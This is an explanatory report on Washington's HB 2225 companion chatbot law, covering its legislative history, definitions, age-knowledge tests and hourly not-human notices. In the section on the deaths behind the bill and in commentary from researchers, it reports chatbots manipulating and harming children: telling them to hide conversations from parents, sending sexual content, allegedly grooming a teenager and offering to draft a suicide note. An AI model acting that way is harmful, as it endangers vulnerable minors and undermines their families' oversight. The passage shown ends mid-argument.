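# Protections for Minors in Washington's Companion Chatbot Law, HB 2225

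## What is HB 2225, and why did Washington pass it?

House Bill 2225 (HB 2225) is a Washington State law that regulates AI companion chatbots, programs that converse like a person and can keep up a relationship with a user. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on March 24, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). The law applies to operators, the people or companies that make such a chatbot available to users in the state or control access to it. Operators must tell every user that the chatbot is not human, and they must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. For minors (anyone under 18), the law adds more frequent reminders, limits on sexual content and restrictions on techniques that deepen or prolong an emotional attachment.

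### What a companion chatbot is

A companion chatbot answers in adaptive, human-like language and can sustain a relationship across several interactions, largely by remembering what the user has said. If a teenager mentions a quarrel with a friend on Monday, the chatbot can ask about it on Wednesday. *AI Companion Chatbots Under Review* (Ruckle, 2025), a slide presentation by Washington's chief privacy officer, describes systems that retain a user's history, express emotion-like responses and carry on a personal dialogue. Many also have a persona. Character.AI, the company at the centre of several lawsuits, lets users create and talk to AI "characters", so a user comes back to a character with a particular name and manner.

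Chatbots also use emotional language to draw users in. Alexis Hiniker, a co-director of the University of Washington's Center for Digital Youth, said in Government Technology's *Washington May Push AI Companies to Add Mental Health Safeguards*, a reprint of a Seattle Times article, that chatbots offer "personal information" of their own to get users to open up. Hiniker had read transcripts in which chatbots told children they didn't need to tell their parents and could just talk to the chatbot. The center's other co-director, Katie Davis, said children are still developing self-control and are more sensitive to social feedback, which makes such designs hard for them to resist.

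All of this is possible with a chatbot that isn't sold as a friend. The governor's examples were ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, general-purpose assistants that many teenagers first use for homework. The statute has its own definition of a companion chatbot, with exceptions for some customer-service bots, game characters, voice assistants and teaching tools.

### How many teenagers use them

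Estimates of how many teenagers use AI for companionship range from about one in eight to nearly three in four, largely because surveys count different things. In autumn 2025, Pew Research Center found that 57% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Earlier that year, the advocacy group Common Sense Media asked the same age group about AI companions as a category and found that 72% had tried one and 52% used one at least a few times a month, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. During Washington's hearings, Sanford (2026) cited a narrower Common Sense Media figure in *Washington state lawmakers look to protect minors from AI chatbots*, reporting that about one in three teens had used AI companions for social interaction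 and relationships, including romantic role-play.

Common Sense Media's newest survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), covered 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Two-thirds (67%) had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12, who are below the minimum age of most popular services. Among the children who had used any kind of AI, 40% had practised conversations or social skills with it, and 37% (a little under a third of all the children surveyed) had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of those who had discussed their feelings or problems said that AI sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people do. Only 5% of all the children would turn to a chatbot first with a personal problem, but the share was 16% among the least happy children.

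Other surveys point the same way, with wide differences in the numbers:

| Survey | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The Jed Foundation, October 2025 to April 2026 | More than 5,500 US middle and high school students | Nearly 3 in 5 used AI when sad, stressed or lonely; more than 1 in 10 talked to it for companionship |
| RAND, published June 2026 | Americans aged 12 to 21 | 19.2% had asked chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier |
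| Gallup, published November 2026 | More than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | 33% had used AI as a companion |

The first row comes from The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity that surveyed schools already enrolled in its programs, so its students are not a random sample. The growth reported in RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) is probably the most useful number for a legislator because it comes from similar surveys a year apart. Gallup's figure is international, and Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, noted that young people in the United States, Canada and Britain showed the least interest in AI overall.

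Lonely and distressed children use chatbots for support more than others do, but the surveys cannot show whether the loneliness and distress or the chatbot use comes first. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, suggested in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that children with worse mental health may seek out AI, which may then make their mental health worse. The evidence for that is preliminary.

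### The deaths behind the bill

Legislators were responding more to the cases of particular children than to surveys. When Governor Ferguson announced the bill in January 2026, his office's *Governor Ferguson announces slate of 6 Governor Request Bills for 2026* described it as partly a response to youth suicides connected to chatbots. Three months earlier, Ruckle's presentation had noted lawsuits by the parents of three children, aged 13, 14 and 16.

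Juliana Peralta, from Colorado, was 13 when she died in November 2023. Police examined her phone, and the chat logs showed Character.AI chatbots introducing sexual content uninvited, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). She asked them to stop in some of her first replies. The logs are the strongest evidence in the three cases of what a chatbot wrote. Her mother believes the exchanges left her ashamed and worsened her mental health.

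Sewell Setzer III died in 2024, aged 14, after an extended relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His parents alleged that the chatbot exploited and sexually groomed him, and legal filings described a message shortly before his death that urged him to "come home". Both families settled with the company in January 2026, while Washington's legislators were considering the bill. The settlements did not establish fault, and neither case produced a verdict on what caused the death.

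Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. NPR reported that ChatGPT had offered to help write his suicide note. Ruckle's slides quote testimony to a US Senate committee that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had. His family sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the case was still open in September 2026. By then NPR had counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harms from chatbots, many involving children.

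### What the legislature found

Legislators set out their reasons in section 1 of Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026). They accepted that companion chatbots may offer benefits, such as accessible emotional support. For minors, though, they saw a greater risk that the line between human and machine would blur, which could lead to emotional dependency, exposure to sexual material or the reinforcement of suicidal thoughts. They considered chatbots different from social media and video games because they can imitate empathy, affection or intimacy.

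The findings in Section 1 cite no study and name no case. Much of their wording, including the passage on dependency and self-harm, was already in Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225*, the draft that the sponsors filed on December 31, 2025, two weeks before the first hearing. The findings therefore record what the sponsors believed before the hearings tested those beliefs.

### Who supported it and who objected

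Representative Lisa Callan sponsored HB 2225 in the House, and Senator Lisa Wellman, who had spent decades in the technology industry, sponsored a matching bill, SB 5984, in the Senate. The governor's office drew partly on a 2025 California law. Legislators in at least 27 states introduced chatbot bills in 2026, according to Sanford (2026) in *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots*.

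Parents, mental health advocates, researchers and former technology workers testified in favour of the bill in January. Jackson Munko, a teenage student from Kirkland who had watched people close to him struggle with self-harm, told a House committee that it was dangerous to have constant access to a system that may reinforce harmful thoughts. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee, told senators that the company had put engagement ahead of children's safety.

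The Washington Technology Industry Association opposed the bills. Its director of government affairs, Amy Harris, argued that legislators were working from "rare, horrific outliers" and would make companies liable for human behaviour that they don't control and can't predict. The committee's chair, Representative Cindy Ryu, asked whether losing a child was an outlier. Harris had a point that the lawsuits are few relative to the number of users, but far more users talk to chatbots about suicide. OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users of all ages. This figure doesn't measure harm done by chatbots, but it means that a rule about how they respond would apply very often.

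Some critics registered their position as "Other" instead of for or against. One was the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon. In its written comments, CCIA (2026) called the Senate bill's definitions unclear and warned that companies might shut minors out. The enacted text no longer has two of the phrases it complained about, a "reasonable person" test in section 3 and a reference to "personal or emotion-based questions". Jon Pincus, who also chose "Other", thought the bill was too weak. In The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, Pincus urged legislators to reject amendments that would weaken enforcement. He later pressed them to protect adults from manipulative techniques as well, but they kept those rules for minors only.

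Most of the opposing testimony concerned individuals' right to sue, which the legislature also kept. Character.AI said it welcomed working with lawmakers. It had recently barred users under 18 in the United States from open-ended chats on its platform.

### The votes

The Senate passed its own version by 38 to 11 on February 12, according to PRIA's *Washington SB 5984*. Five days later the House passed HB 2225 by 69 to 28, according to FastDemocracy's *Concerning regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots*. HB 2225 went forward, and the Senate amended it and approved it by 43 to 5 on March 6. The House accepted the changes by 74 to 21 on March 11. Opposition had shrunk in both chambers. A separate bill to create civil liability for suicides linked to AI never reached a vote in either chamber, The Spokesman-Review reported in *Ferguson signs AI protection bills as public increasingly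 embraces the technology*.

### How the law is built

After the findings and definitions, the operative rules fill four short sections.

| Section | Whom it protects | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | All users | A notice that the chatbot is not human, at the start and at least every three hours; reasonable measures to stop it claiming to be human |
| 4 | Minors | The same notice at least every hour; reasonable measures against sexual content, manipulative engagement techniques and claims to be human |
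| 5 | All users | A crisis protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, with referrals to help; publication of the protocol and of the number of referrals in the previous year |
| 6 | Not applicable | Makes any violation a breach of the Consumer Protection Act, Washington's general statute against unfair or deceptive business practices |

The suicide and self-harm rules in section 5 apply to users of all ages, so an operator owes a suicidal adult the same crisis referral as a suicidal minor. The rules also cover teenagers who give a false age, because they apply whatever the operator knows or believes about a user's age. Section 4 applies only if the operator knows that the user is a minor or if the chatbot is "directed to minors".

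Most of the safeguards require "reasonable measures", a phrase the law does not define. In ordinary legal usage, it means the precautions a sensible company would take in the circumstances, not a guaranteed result. If a chatbot sent a sexual message to a 15-year-old, an operator that had built filters, tested them and fixed the failures it found could still argue that it had complied. An operator that had never tested its filters would have a much weaker case. Press accounts tended to omit this distinction. For example, Nickelsburg (2026) wrote in *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors* that the bill "forbids" sexually explicit conversations with underage users, but the text requires reasonable measures to prevent them.

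The duties to show notices, maintain a crisis protocol, refer users to crisis resources and publish the yearly count carry no such qualification. If an hourly reminder fails to appear, the operator cannot defend itself by arguing that it made a reasonable effort. The law is therefore strictest about the duties that are easiest to check. For sexual content and emotional manipulation, where the lawsuits allege some of the worst conduct, a court must decide how much effort was enough.

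## Which chatbots are covered, and when does a user count as a minor?

These duties apply only if the product meets the law's definition of an AI companion chatbot. The stricter duties in section 4 apply only if the operator also knows the user is a minor or the chatbot is "directed to minors". The law defines the product in some detail but does not define either age test.

### The definition

HB 2225, as passed by the Washington State Legislature, defines an AI companion chatbot as an artificial intelligence system that meets three conditions. It has a natural language interface, it answers users in an "adaptive, human-like" way, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features", and it is able to keep up a relationship over "multiple interactions".

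Artificial intelligence here means machine learning and related techniques that use data to train statistical models. Any product built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, meets this definition, but a simple help bot does not if programmers wrote all its answers in advance. A natural language interface lets the user type or speak ordinary sentences.

Responses are adaptive and human-like if they change with what the user writes and read like a person's. Anthropomorphic features are human traits in a machine, such as a name, a personality or talk of feelings. The words "including by" leave some doubt about whether a chatbot must have such features or can be human-like in other ways. This rarely matters in practice, because nearly every chatbot on the market refers to itself as "I" and "me", which Pincus argued in The Nexus of Privacy constantly implies that it is a person.

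The hardest element to interpret is the ability to sustain a relationship, because the law defines neither "relationship" nor "interaction". Pinto and Nalaschi (2026), in *Washington Legislature Passes Consumer-Facing Interactive AI Bill with Private Right of Action*, warned that the definition could arguably cover many common chatbots as long as they recognise users between sessions. BakerHostetler, another law firm, concluded in *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) that the legislature wanted a narrow definition, because the exceptions refer repeatedly to emotional responses, open-ended companionship and sustained relationships. The broad reading fits the wording better, since a system only has to be "able" to sustain a relationship. But the legislature's findings refer to imitated empathy, affection and intimacy, and a court could reasonably hold that remembering details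 such as a customer's shoe size does not amount to sustaining a relationship.

The law also limits who counts as a user and who counts as an operator. A user is someone who interacts with the chatbot "for personal use", so a bot that only employees use for work falls outside the law. The bill's first draft also treated anyone who "develops" a companion chatbot as an operator, but the final text dropped that word, so a company that trains an AI model and licenses it to an app maker is probably not the operator of the app. It is still the operator of any chatbot it offers to the public itself.

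### The four exceptions

Each exception comes with conditions, and a product that breaks them loses the exception.

| Exception | What it covers | What cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Business bots | Bots used only for a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research, technical assistance or customer service | Any other use; or sustaining a relationship across interactions and producing outputs likely to elicit emotional responses |
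| Video game bots | Features of a game, gaming system or gaming app that reply only about the game | The ability to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a dialogue on unrelated topics |
| Voice assistants | Stand-alone devices that work as a speaker and voice-activated assistant | Sustaining a relationship across interactions, or producing outputs likely to elicit emotional responses |
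| Narrow educational tools | Tools used in school or instructional settings and designed solely for specific, curriculum-aligned objectives | A broader purpose or setting, or open-ended conversational companionship |

The exceptions for business bots and voice assistants have similar conditions, but one joins them with "and" and the other with "or". As Pinto and Nalaschi read the clause, a business bot loses its exception only if it both sustains a relationship and produces emotional outputs, while a smart speaker loses its exception if it does either. A bank's service bot could therefore sustain a relationship with a customer and stay exempt, as long as it didn't produce emotional outputs.

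Pinto and Nalaschi also noticed that the first half of the business condition repeats part of the definition. Only the phrase "likely to elicit emotional responses" therefore separates exempt bots from the rest, and the law doesn't explain what counts as emotional or how to measure it. Even a message that a birthday present will arrive late can upset a customer. A court would probably look for something more than ordinary annoyance or relief, but the text doesn't require it to.

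A product that loses its exception does not automatically fall under the law. It must still meet every element of the definition.

### Five products

A general assistant with memory, such as ChatGPT, almost certainly qualifies as a companion chatbot. It answers in adaptive, human-like language, and its memory lets it return to a personal subject days later. The exception for productivity and analysis covers only bots with no other use, and some teenagers also use these assistants for emotional support. It is less clear whether an assistant with no memory between conversations qualifies. A teenager can still reopen the same long conversation every evening for a month, and the law does not specify whether each return counts as a new interaction.

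A role-play companion app is the clearest example of a covered chatbot. Its product is an ongoing relationship with a character that has a fixed personality. The maker could not avoid the law by calling the app a game, because the characters can talk about almost anything.

A shop's service bot that tracks parcels and handles returns normally falls outside the law. Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots*, a law firm's guide for businesses, describes HB 2225 as a law about chatbots "that act like friends or companions", and a returns bot doesn't act like one. The shop's design choices can change that. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, warned that a company trying to build brand loyalty through a chatbot "may easily stray" into regulated territory. If the shop gives its bot a name, lets it remember a customer's wedding plans and has it ask afterwards how the day went, the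 bot arguably sustains a relationship, and the shop intends its messages to please. BakerHostetler advised operators of purely functional chatbots to consider safeguards that stop users from forming an ongoing relationship with the bot.

A game character is exempt if it can talk only about the game. A blacksmith in a fantasy game who discusses only swords and quests can qualify, but he loses the exemption if the studio connects him to a large language model and a player can talk to him about being bullied at school. The character must be one that "cannot" discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, so a filter that usually works is not enough. If the blacksmith keeps no memory of the player between sessions, the studio can still argue that he is unable to sustain a relationship and was therefore never a companion chatbot.

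A homework tutor is exempt if a school uses it for particular lessons and it offers no open-ended companionship. A tutoring app that a parent buys for home use may or may not be exempt, because the exception covers "school or instructional settings" and a home might not count as one. *The Rest of the West*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, noted that the law could still cover more advanced or interactive tutors. A tutor that remembers a student was nervous before an exam and chats about her friends afterwards would be hard to fit within the exception.

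The bill that the Washington House passed in February excluded educational entities from the definition of an operator. The Senate adopted an amendment by Senator Wellman on March 6, according to FastDemocracy, and the resulting text exempted narrow educational tools instead. A school district that gives its students a general assistant is therefore not exempt just because it runs schools, although it could argue that assigned schoolwork is not "personal use".

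### Why the law reaches products that nobody sells as companions

HB 2225 defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do. The Future of Privacy Forum explained that such a definition can cover AI tutors, coaching assistants and general-purpose chatbots even if companionship is not their main function, because the developer's intent is irrelevant.

The first draft of Washington's bill used a different test, based on behaviour. It covered systems that simulated a human-like relationship by retaining information about the user, asking unprompted "personal or emotion-based questions", and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Pincus told readers of The Nexus of Privacy and the House committee that a developer could avoid the law by having its chatbot make leading statements instead of asking questions, since "You seem sad today" would get the same reply as "Are you sad?" CCIA feared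 that the wording about questions was too broad and might cover customer service bots, productivity tools and wellness apps that respond to users' goals. In February, both chambers replaced the behaviour test with the present one, which closed the loophole Pincus had identified but did little to narrow the law's scope.

Other legislators have focused on the developer's purpose. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026) describes a group of bills, modelled on the proposed federal GUARD Act, that cover chatbots designed or marketed to simulate an interpersonal or emotional relationship. This definition is easier for companies to apply, but it could miss a chatbot marketed as a homework assistant, even if a lonely 14-year-old confides in it every night. A capability test fits how teenagers use chatbots, but a new feature, such as memory, can bring a product under the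 law even if the company never thought of it as a companion.

Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska went further by covering any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). By contrast, NPR reported that some of the laws enacted in 2026 exempt the majority of the most popular chatbots. In Washington, an operator seeking such an exemption would have to rely on the business exception, where the word "only" makes it difficult for a general assistant to qualify.

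Early drafts also exempted general-purpose AI models, the underlying systems on which companies build many products, unless someone offered them as a companion or they behaved as one. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 5984* (2026), the version that the Senate passed in February, kept the exemption, but the House dropped it from HB 2225. The deletion probably made little difference. The exemption would not have protected an assistant that behaved as a companion, and developers who only supply a model gained some protection when lawmakers removed "develops" from the definition of an operator.

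### How the age tests changed

The knowledge standard in section 4 applies to each user separately, so a 16-year-old who gives a false age may not get the protections that another 16-year-old gets on the same product. The "directed to" test applies to the whole product, so the operator of a chatbot aimed at teenagers must show hourly notices to all users, including adults.

Neither test requires an operator to check anyone's age. The law defines neither phrase, although the bill defined "knows" for a few weeks.

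| Version, 2025–26 | What makes a system a companion | What triggers the duties to minors | Definition of "knows" |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill as filed, December 31 | Three behaviours | Knowledge | None |
| House committee's version, January 23 | Three behaviours | Knowledge, or "directed to minors" | Broad |
| Senate committee's version, early February | Three behaviours | Knowledge, or "directed to minors" | Broad |
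| Senate-passed version of SB 5984, February 12 | Capability | Knowledge, or "directed to minors" | None |
| House-passed version of HB 2225, February 17 | Capability | Knowledge, or "directed to minors" | None |
| Final text, March 11 | Capability | Knowledge, or "directed to minors" | None |

Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the House committee's version, defined "knows" to include "all information and inferences known to an operator" about a person's age, from any source. The definition listed an age given when opening an account, an age the user mentioned in a chat the operator had a right to access, and any age the operator attributed to the user for purposes such as advertising. It explicitly did not require operators to start collecting data they would not otherwise collect. Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5984* (2026) had the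 same wording.

The bill texts don't explain why both chambers removed the definition. An operator will argue that legislators considered a broad meaning and rejected it. A family could reply that legislators left the word to its ordinary meaning, which a court can still read broadly. The deletion also removed the sentence about data collection, but nothing in the final text suggests that operators must now investigate users' ages.

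### What children's privacy law can and cannot settle

Lawyers will look for guidance in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 federal law that generally requires parental consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. COPPA similarly applies to services "directed to children" and to operators with "actual knowledge" that they are collecting information from a child.

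The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, decides whether a service is directed to children by weighing evidence including the service's subject matter, visual content, music, use of animated characters, advertising and actual audience. In 2025 the FTC added marketing plans, user reviews and the ages of users on similar services. A general-audience service is not "directed to children" just because some of its users are children.

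The FTC has long held that the actual knowledge standard does not require a general-audience service to investigate its visitors' ages. The service may still acquire actual knowledge, for instance if a child gives an age or school grade at registration or a parent contacts the company. FTC guidance says a service may also acquire it from a child's online comment, for example if the operator monitors posts, an employee sees the comment or someone alerts the company to it. A child's unread message is, on its own, a weaker basis for actual knowledge.

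Courts applying Washington's Consumer Protection Act are to be guided by federal decisions on similar matters, so COPPA is a natural place to start in deciding whether a chatbot is aimed at minors. It is only a guide, partly because the ages differ. Cartoon animals and nursery songs help identify a service for eight-year-olds, but they are little help in deciding whether a romance chatbot set in a high school is aimed at 16-year-olds or 25-year-olds. COPPA also concerns data collection, while section 4 of HB 2225 concerns what a chatbot says and does.

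HB 2225 also differs from COPPA in wording, using "knows" instead of "actual knowledge" and "minors" instead of "children". The two tests are easy to confuse. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, described Washington's test as "actual knowledge or directed to children", a phrase that resembles COPPA's wording but does not appear in the Washington statute. Gluck expected that the "directed to minors" part of the test might cover services whose features or marketing appeal to children, and noted that the law gives no agency the power to make rules clarifying it. Colorado's attorney general proposed rules under that state's chatbot law in August 2026, but Tobey and colleagues found no comparable guidance in the other states.

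A chatbot advertised to high school students seems to be directed to minors, and a separate teen version of a general assistant probably is too. It is less clear how the test would apply to a platform with thousands of characters. If each character counts as a separate chatbot, one based on a children's cartoon could be directed to minors even though the platform as a whole is not.

### A 15-year-old with an adult birth date

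Suppose a 15-year-old in Spokane signs up for a general-purpose assistant with memory and enters a birth date that makes her 21. Three weeks later she asks for help with her ninth-grade biology homework, and the assistant helps her. American ninth-graders are usually 14 or 15. Does the operator now know that she is a minor?

On a narrow reading, the company does not know that the user is a minor. The Future of Privacy Forum understands Washington's test as actual knowledge, and the only age in the company's records is 21. No employee has read the message, and an adult could have written something similar, perhaps a parent with a child's worksheet or someone returning to finish school. The bill's history also supports the company, since legislators deleted a definition that covered inferences about age. They also kept "knows" instead of writing "knows or has reason to know", the kind of test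 that most companion chatbot laws use, according to Tobey and colleagues. Oregon chose "reason to believe". Those longer phrases would add nothing if "knows" already covered everything a company should have worked out.

The broad reading starts from the fact that a company can know things only through its employees, records and systems. The girl's message is on the operator's servers, and the assistant used it to choose the level of its answer. If the assistant's memory also stored a note that the user is in ninth grade, the product will keep using that fact in later conversations. Limiting knowledge to what an employee has personally read would make the duty almost meaningless for a service that handles millions of chats automatically. The deleted definition began with "includes", so her family could argue that it only gave examples of what "knows" already meant. BakerHostetler thought a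 broad reading could cover minors who identify themselves in a conversation, those whose profiles refer indirectly to their age, and users whom others report as underage. The firm also expected courts to hear narrower arguments.

The homework question alone is probably not enough, because it is ambiguous and contradicts the birth date the operator has. The family's case would be much stronger if she had written "I'm 15", if the assistant had saved her grade, or if her mother had emailed the company, because the operator would then be relying on a birth date it had reason to doubt from its own records. Even then, the duties in section 4 would begin only when the operator acquired that knowledge, so they would not cover the first three weeks.

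### Does the law reward not asking?

The law gives operators some incentive not to ask users' ages. An operator that asks for birth dates will learn that some of its users are minors, and must then give them hourly notices and the other protections. An operator that never asks will know of fewer minors and have fewer duties, unless its chatbot is directed to minors. BakerHostetler noted that the law creates no affirmative duty to learn or verify a user's age.

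Opponents of the bill predicted the opposite problem. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), testimony from a libertarian think tank, argued that the vague knowledge standard would lead companies to collect too much personal information or to restrict lawful services for everyone. Both predictions could come true for different companies. A large operator with a reputation to protect may check ages rather than have to explain to a jury why it ignored obvious signs. A small role-play app whose income depends on romantic chat has more reason to avoid learning its users' ages.

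Not knowing users' ages gives a company only limited protection. American courts often treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it, so a company that told its staff not to look at signs of age would invite the argument that it knew some users were minors. Other states' laws also make ignorance less useful to companies that operate nationally. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that California, for example, adopted a law in September 2026 that requires operators to determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone.

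An operator can give all its Washington users the protections for minors. The Future of Privacy Forum thought that some companies might adopt hourly notices for everyone because this is simpler than running two schedules. But a service that sells sexual content or romantic bonds to adults would have to restrict its own product if it applied the limits on them to everyone.

### Age prediction and closing chats to minors

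The largest companies have already moved away from relying on a declared birth date. In January 2026 OpenAI began introducing a system in ChatGPT that predicts whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It uses signals such as how long the account has existed, what times of day the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. OpenAI gives a more restricted version of ChatGPT to users it predicts are minors and to those whose age it isn't confident about. Adults given the restricted version can restore full access by verifying their age, for example with a selfie.

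A prediction that a user is a minor may not count as knowledge. A service might have a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and a system that correctly flags 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a flagged user would have a two-in-three chance of being under 18. Most people would call that a good reason to suspect that the user is a minor, and Oregon's wording covers such suspicion. The definition that Washington's legislators deleted would have settled the question, because it counted any age that an operator attributed to a user. Under the final text, the operator's conduct may matter more than the probability that a user is a minor. A company that moves a user into its teen version and describes the change as a protection for minors would struggle to deny later that it knew the user was a minor.

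The same system would miss 10,000 minors in this example. Prediction may help the operator defend its treatment of these users, because the operator can show that it looked for signs of age and found none. A company that never looked has no such evidence, although it also has fewer flagged users to protect. Prediction therefore also tends to increase the number of children who receive the safeguards.

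Character.AI took a more drastic step by banning minors from open-ended chat, effective November 2025. The company began using age assurance to enforce the ban but let teenagers keep using other features, such as interactive stories. The ban predated the bill and came while several families were suing the company, so it isn't evidence for CCIA's warning that Washington's rules might lead companies to shut minors out.

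HB 2225 allows operators to exclude minors but does not require it. If the age checks work, exclusion protects minors from the conversations at issue in the lawsuits, but it also takes away any support they got from the chatbot. Some may go to services with weaker checks. A 15-year-old who passes as an adult gets the adult product, and section 4 protects her there only if the operator knows her age or the chatbot is directed to minors.

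## Do hourly reminders that a chatbot is not human protect children?

There is little evidence that reminders alone protect children. In two large experiments in 2026, telling adults that a chatbot was AI changed neither their opinion of it nor its influence on them. There is less research on minors, and the most relevant studies did not test recurring notices during live conversations. HB 2225 also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, which addresses deception more directly.

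### When a notice is due

The final text of HB 2225 requires a notice that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human" at the start of an interaction, then at least every hour for minors and every three hours for other users.

If a 15-year-old whose age the operator knows chats from 4:00 to 7:30 pm without stopping, she is due four notices, at 4, 5, 6 and 7 pm. An adult having the same conversation is due two, at 4 and 7 pm. If both stopped after 40 minutes, each would get one notice, so the shorter interval helps minors only in long sessions.

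The bill's first draft set the interval at three hours for minors too. In January 14 testimony published by The Nexus of Privacy, Pincus told the House committee that a notice every three hours wasn't enough to counter a chatbot that constantly refers to itself in the first person. Nine days later, the committee's version cut the interval for minors to one hour, though a chatbot can still say "I" hundreds of times in that hour.

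Washington doesn't require operators to encourage breaks, in the hourly notice or elsewhere, but it restricts statements that discourage minors from taking them. California and Oregon require a prompt to take a break, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted.

### What ends a "continuous" interaction

The law doesn't specify how long a pause must be to end a continuous interaction. The Future of Privacy Forum raised this problem with California's similar wording, asking whether a user who leaves for a few minutes to use the restroom returns to the same interaction or a new one.

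A teenager should get regular notices whether or not a pause ends the interaction. If it does, her return begins a new interaction and a notice is due immediately. If it doesn't, the hourly clock keeps running. The risk is that an operator could combine the two readings, arguing that a ten-minute pause restarts the clock because the interaction is no longer "continuous", but that reopening the same conversation is not the "beginning" of an interaction. A teenager who chatted all evening in 50-minute stretches, with ten-minute breaks, would then see only one notice.

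The bill's history gives that argument some support. According to the Washington State Legislature's records, the first draft and the committee's version both required another notice whenever the user began "a new session", but the text the House sent to the Senate in February omitted this requirement. However, the definition of a companion chatbot refers to a relationship across "multiple interactions", which suggests that separate visits are separate interactions. A court would also hesitate to accept a reading that lets an operator avoid most of the notices.

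Researchers who measure chatbot use have to choose how long a period of inactivity ends a session. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on an AI platform, used 30 minutes and repeated the analysis with 60 and 90. HB 2225 adopts none of these figures. A cautious operator could avoid choosing a cut-off by showing a notice each time a minor returns and again an hour after the most recent notice.

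### How the notice must look or sound

The notice must be "clear and conspicuous", a phrase the law does not define. In consumer law it generally means that an ordinary person would notice and understand the message. The operator chooses the wording, size and position, and whether the message comes from the app or the chatbot.

A pop-up that the user has to close would probably qualify as the required notification, but pale grey text at the bottom of the screen probably would not. A permanent banner is a harder case. It is always visible, but the operator has to provide the notification at set times, and users may stop noticing a label that never changes. In voice chat, a teenager with her phone in her pocket won't see a banner, so a spoken notice would be safer for the operator.

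The Reason Foundation criticised much of the bill as vague but considered the disclosure rule far more concrete than the attempts to regulate tone and emotion. This is true of the hourly schedule, apart from the problem of pauses, but less true of the form of the notice.

### The ban on claiming to be human

The duty to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human applies even when a user directly asks whether it is. The duty also covers any output that contradicts the notice, such as a message telling a teenager to ignore the pop-up because "the company makes me show that".

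The first draft had no rule against chatbots claiming to be human. The House committee added an absolute duty to prevent these claims in the January version. In February, the House softened the duty to "reasonable measures", so an occasional failure isn't automatically a violation.

The law contains no exception for role-play. If a user asks a character called Emma whether she is real, and she replies that she is 17 and lives in Tacoma, she is claiming to be human, even if the user chose the character and knows it is invented. A vampire character who insists that he isn't a computer program contradicts the notice, though he doesn't claim to be human.

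An operator could argue that a line in an obvious fiction doesn't conflict with the notice, or that reasonable measures leave room for stories. Either argument is much weaker if the user steps outside the story and sincerely asks whether the chatbot is human. A practical solution would be for the chatbot to answer truthfully and then resume the story. The Future of Privacy Forum saw this duty as a shift from disclosure to design, since an operator can't meet it just by adding a label.

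### The case for reminders

Legislators feared that the line between human and machine would blur for minors, and recurring reminders are meant to keep it clear. The legislature also listed transparency as a goal in its own right. A user is entitled to know what she is talking to, even if knowing doesn't change how she feels about it.

The argument for reminders is strongest for younger children. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) cites earlier research in which younger adolescents were more likely than older ones to attribute human qualities to chatbots, and some described them as friends similar to their human friends. A notice may tell an 11-year-old, or a teenager whose chatbot has told her it is a real person, something that an adult already knows.

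### The case against them

The main argument against mandatory reminders comes from Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University. They published it in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* on February 18, 2026, the day after the House passed HB 2225. Their article is an opinion paper that draws on other people's research. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they were responding to laws such as those in New York and California.

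They argue first that people who form relationships with chatbots usually know they are talking to a machine and become attached anyway. Most of the users of Replika, a companion app, who were interviewed for *Digital Companionship* (2025) described emotional connections at least as strong as those with people, though they knew the chatbot was artificial.

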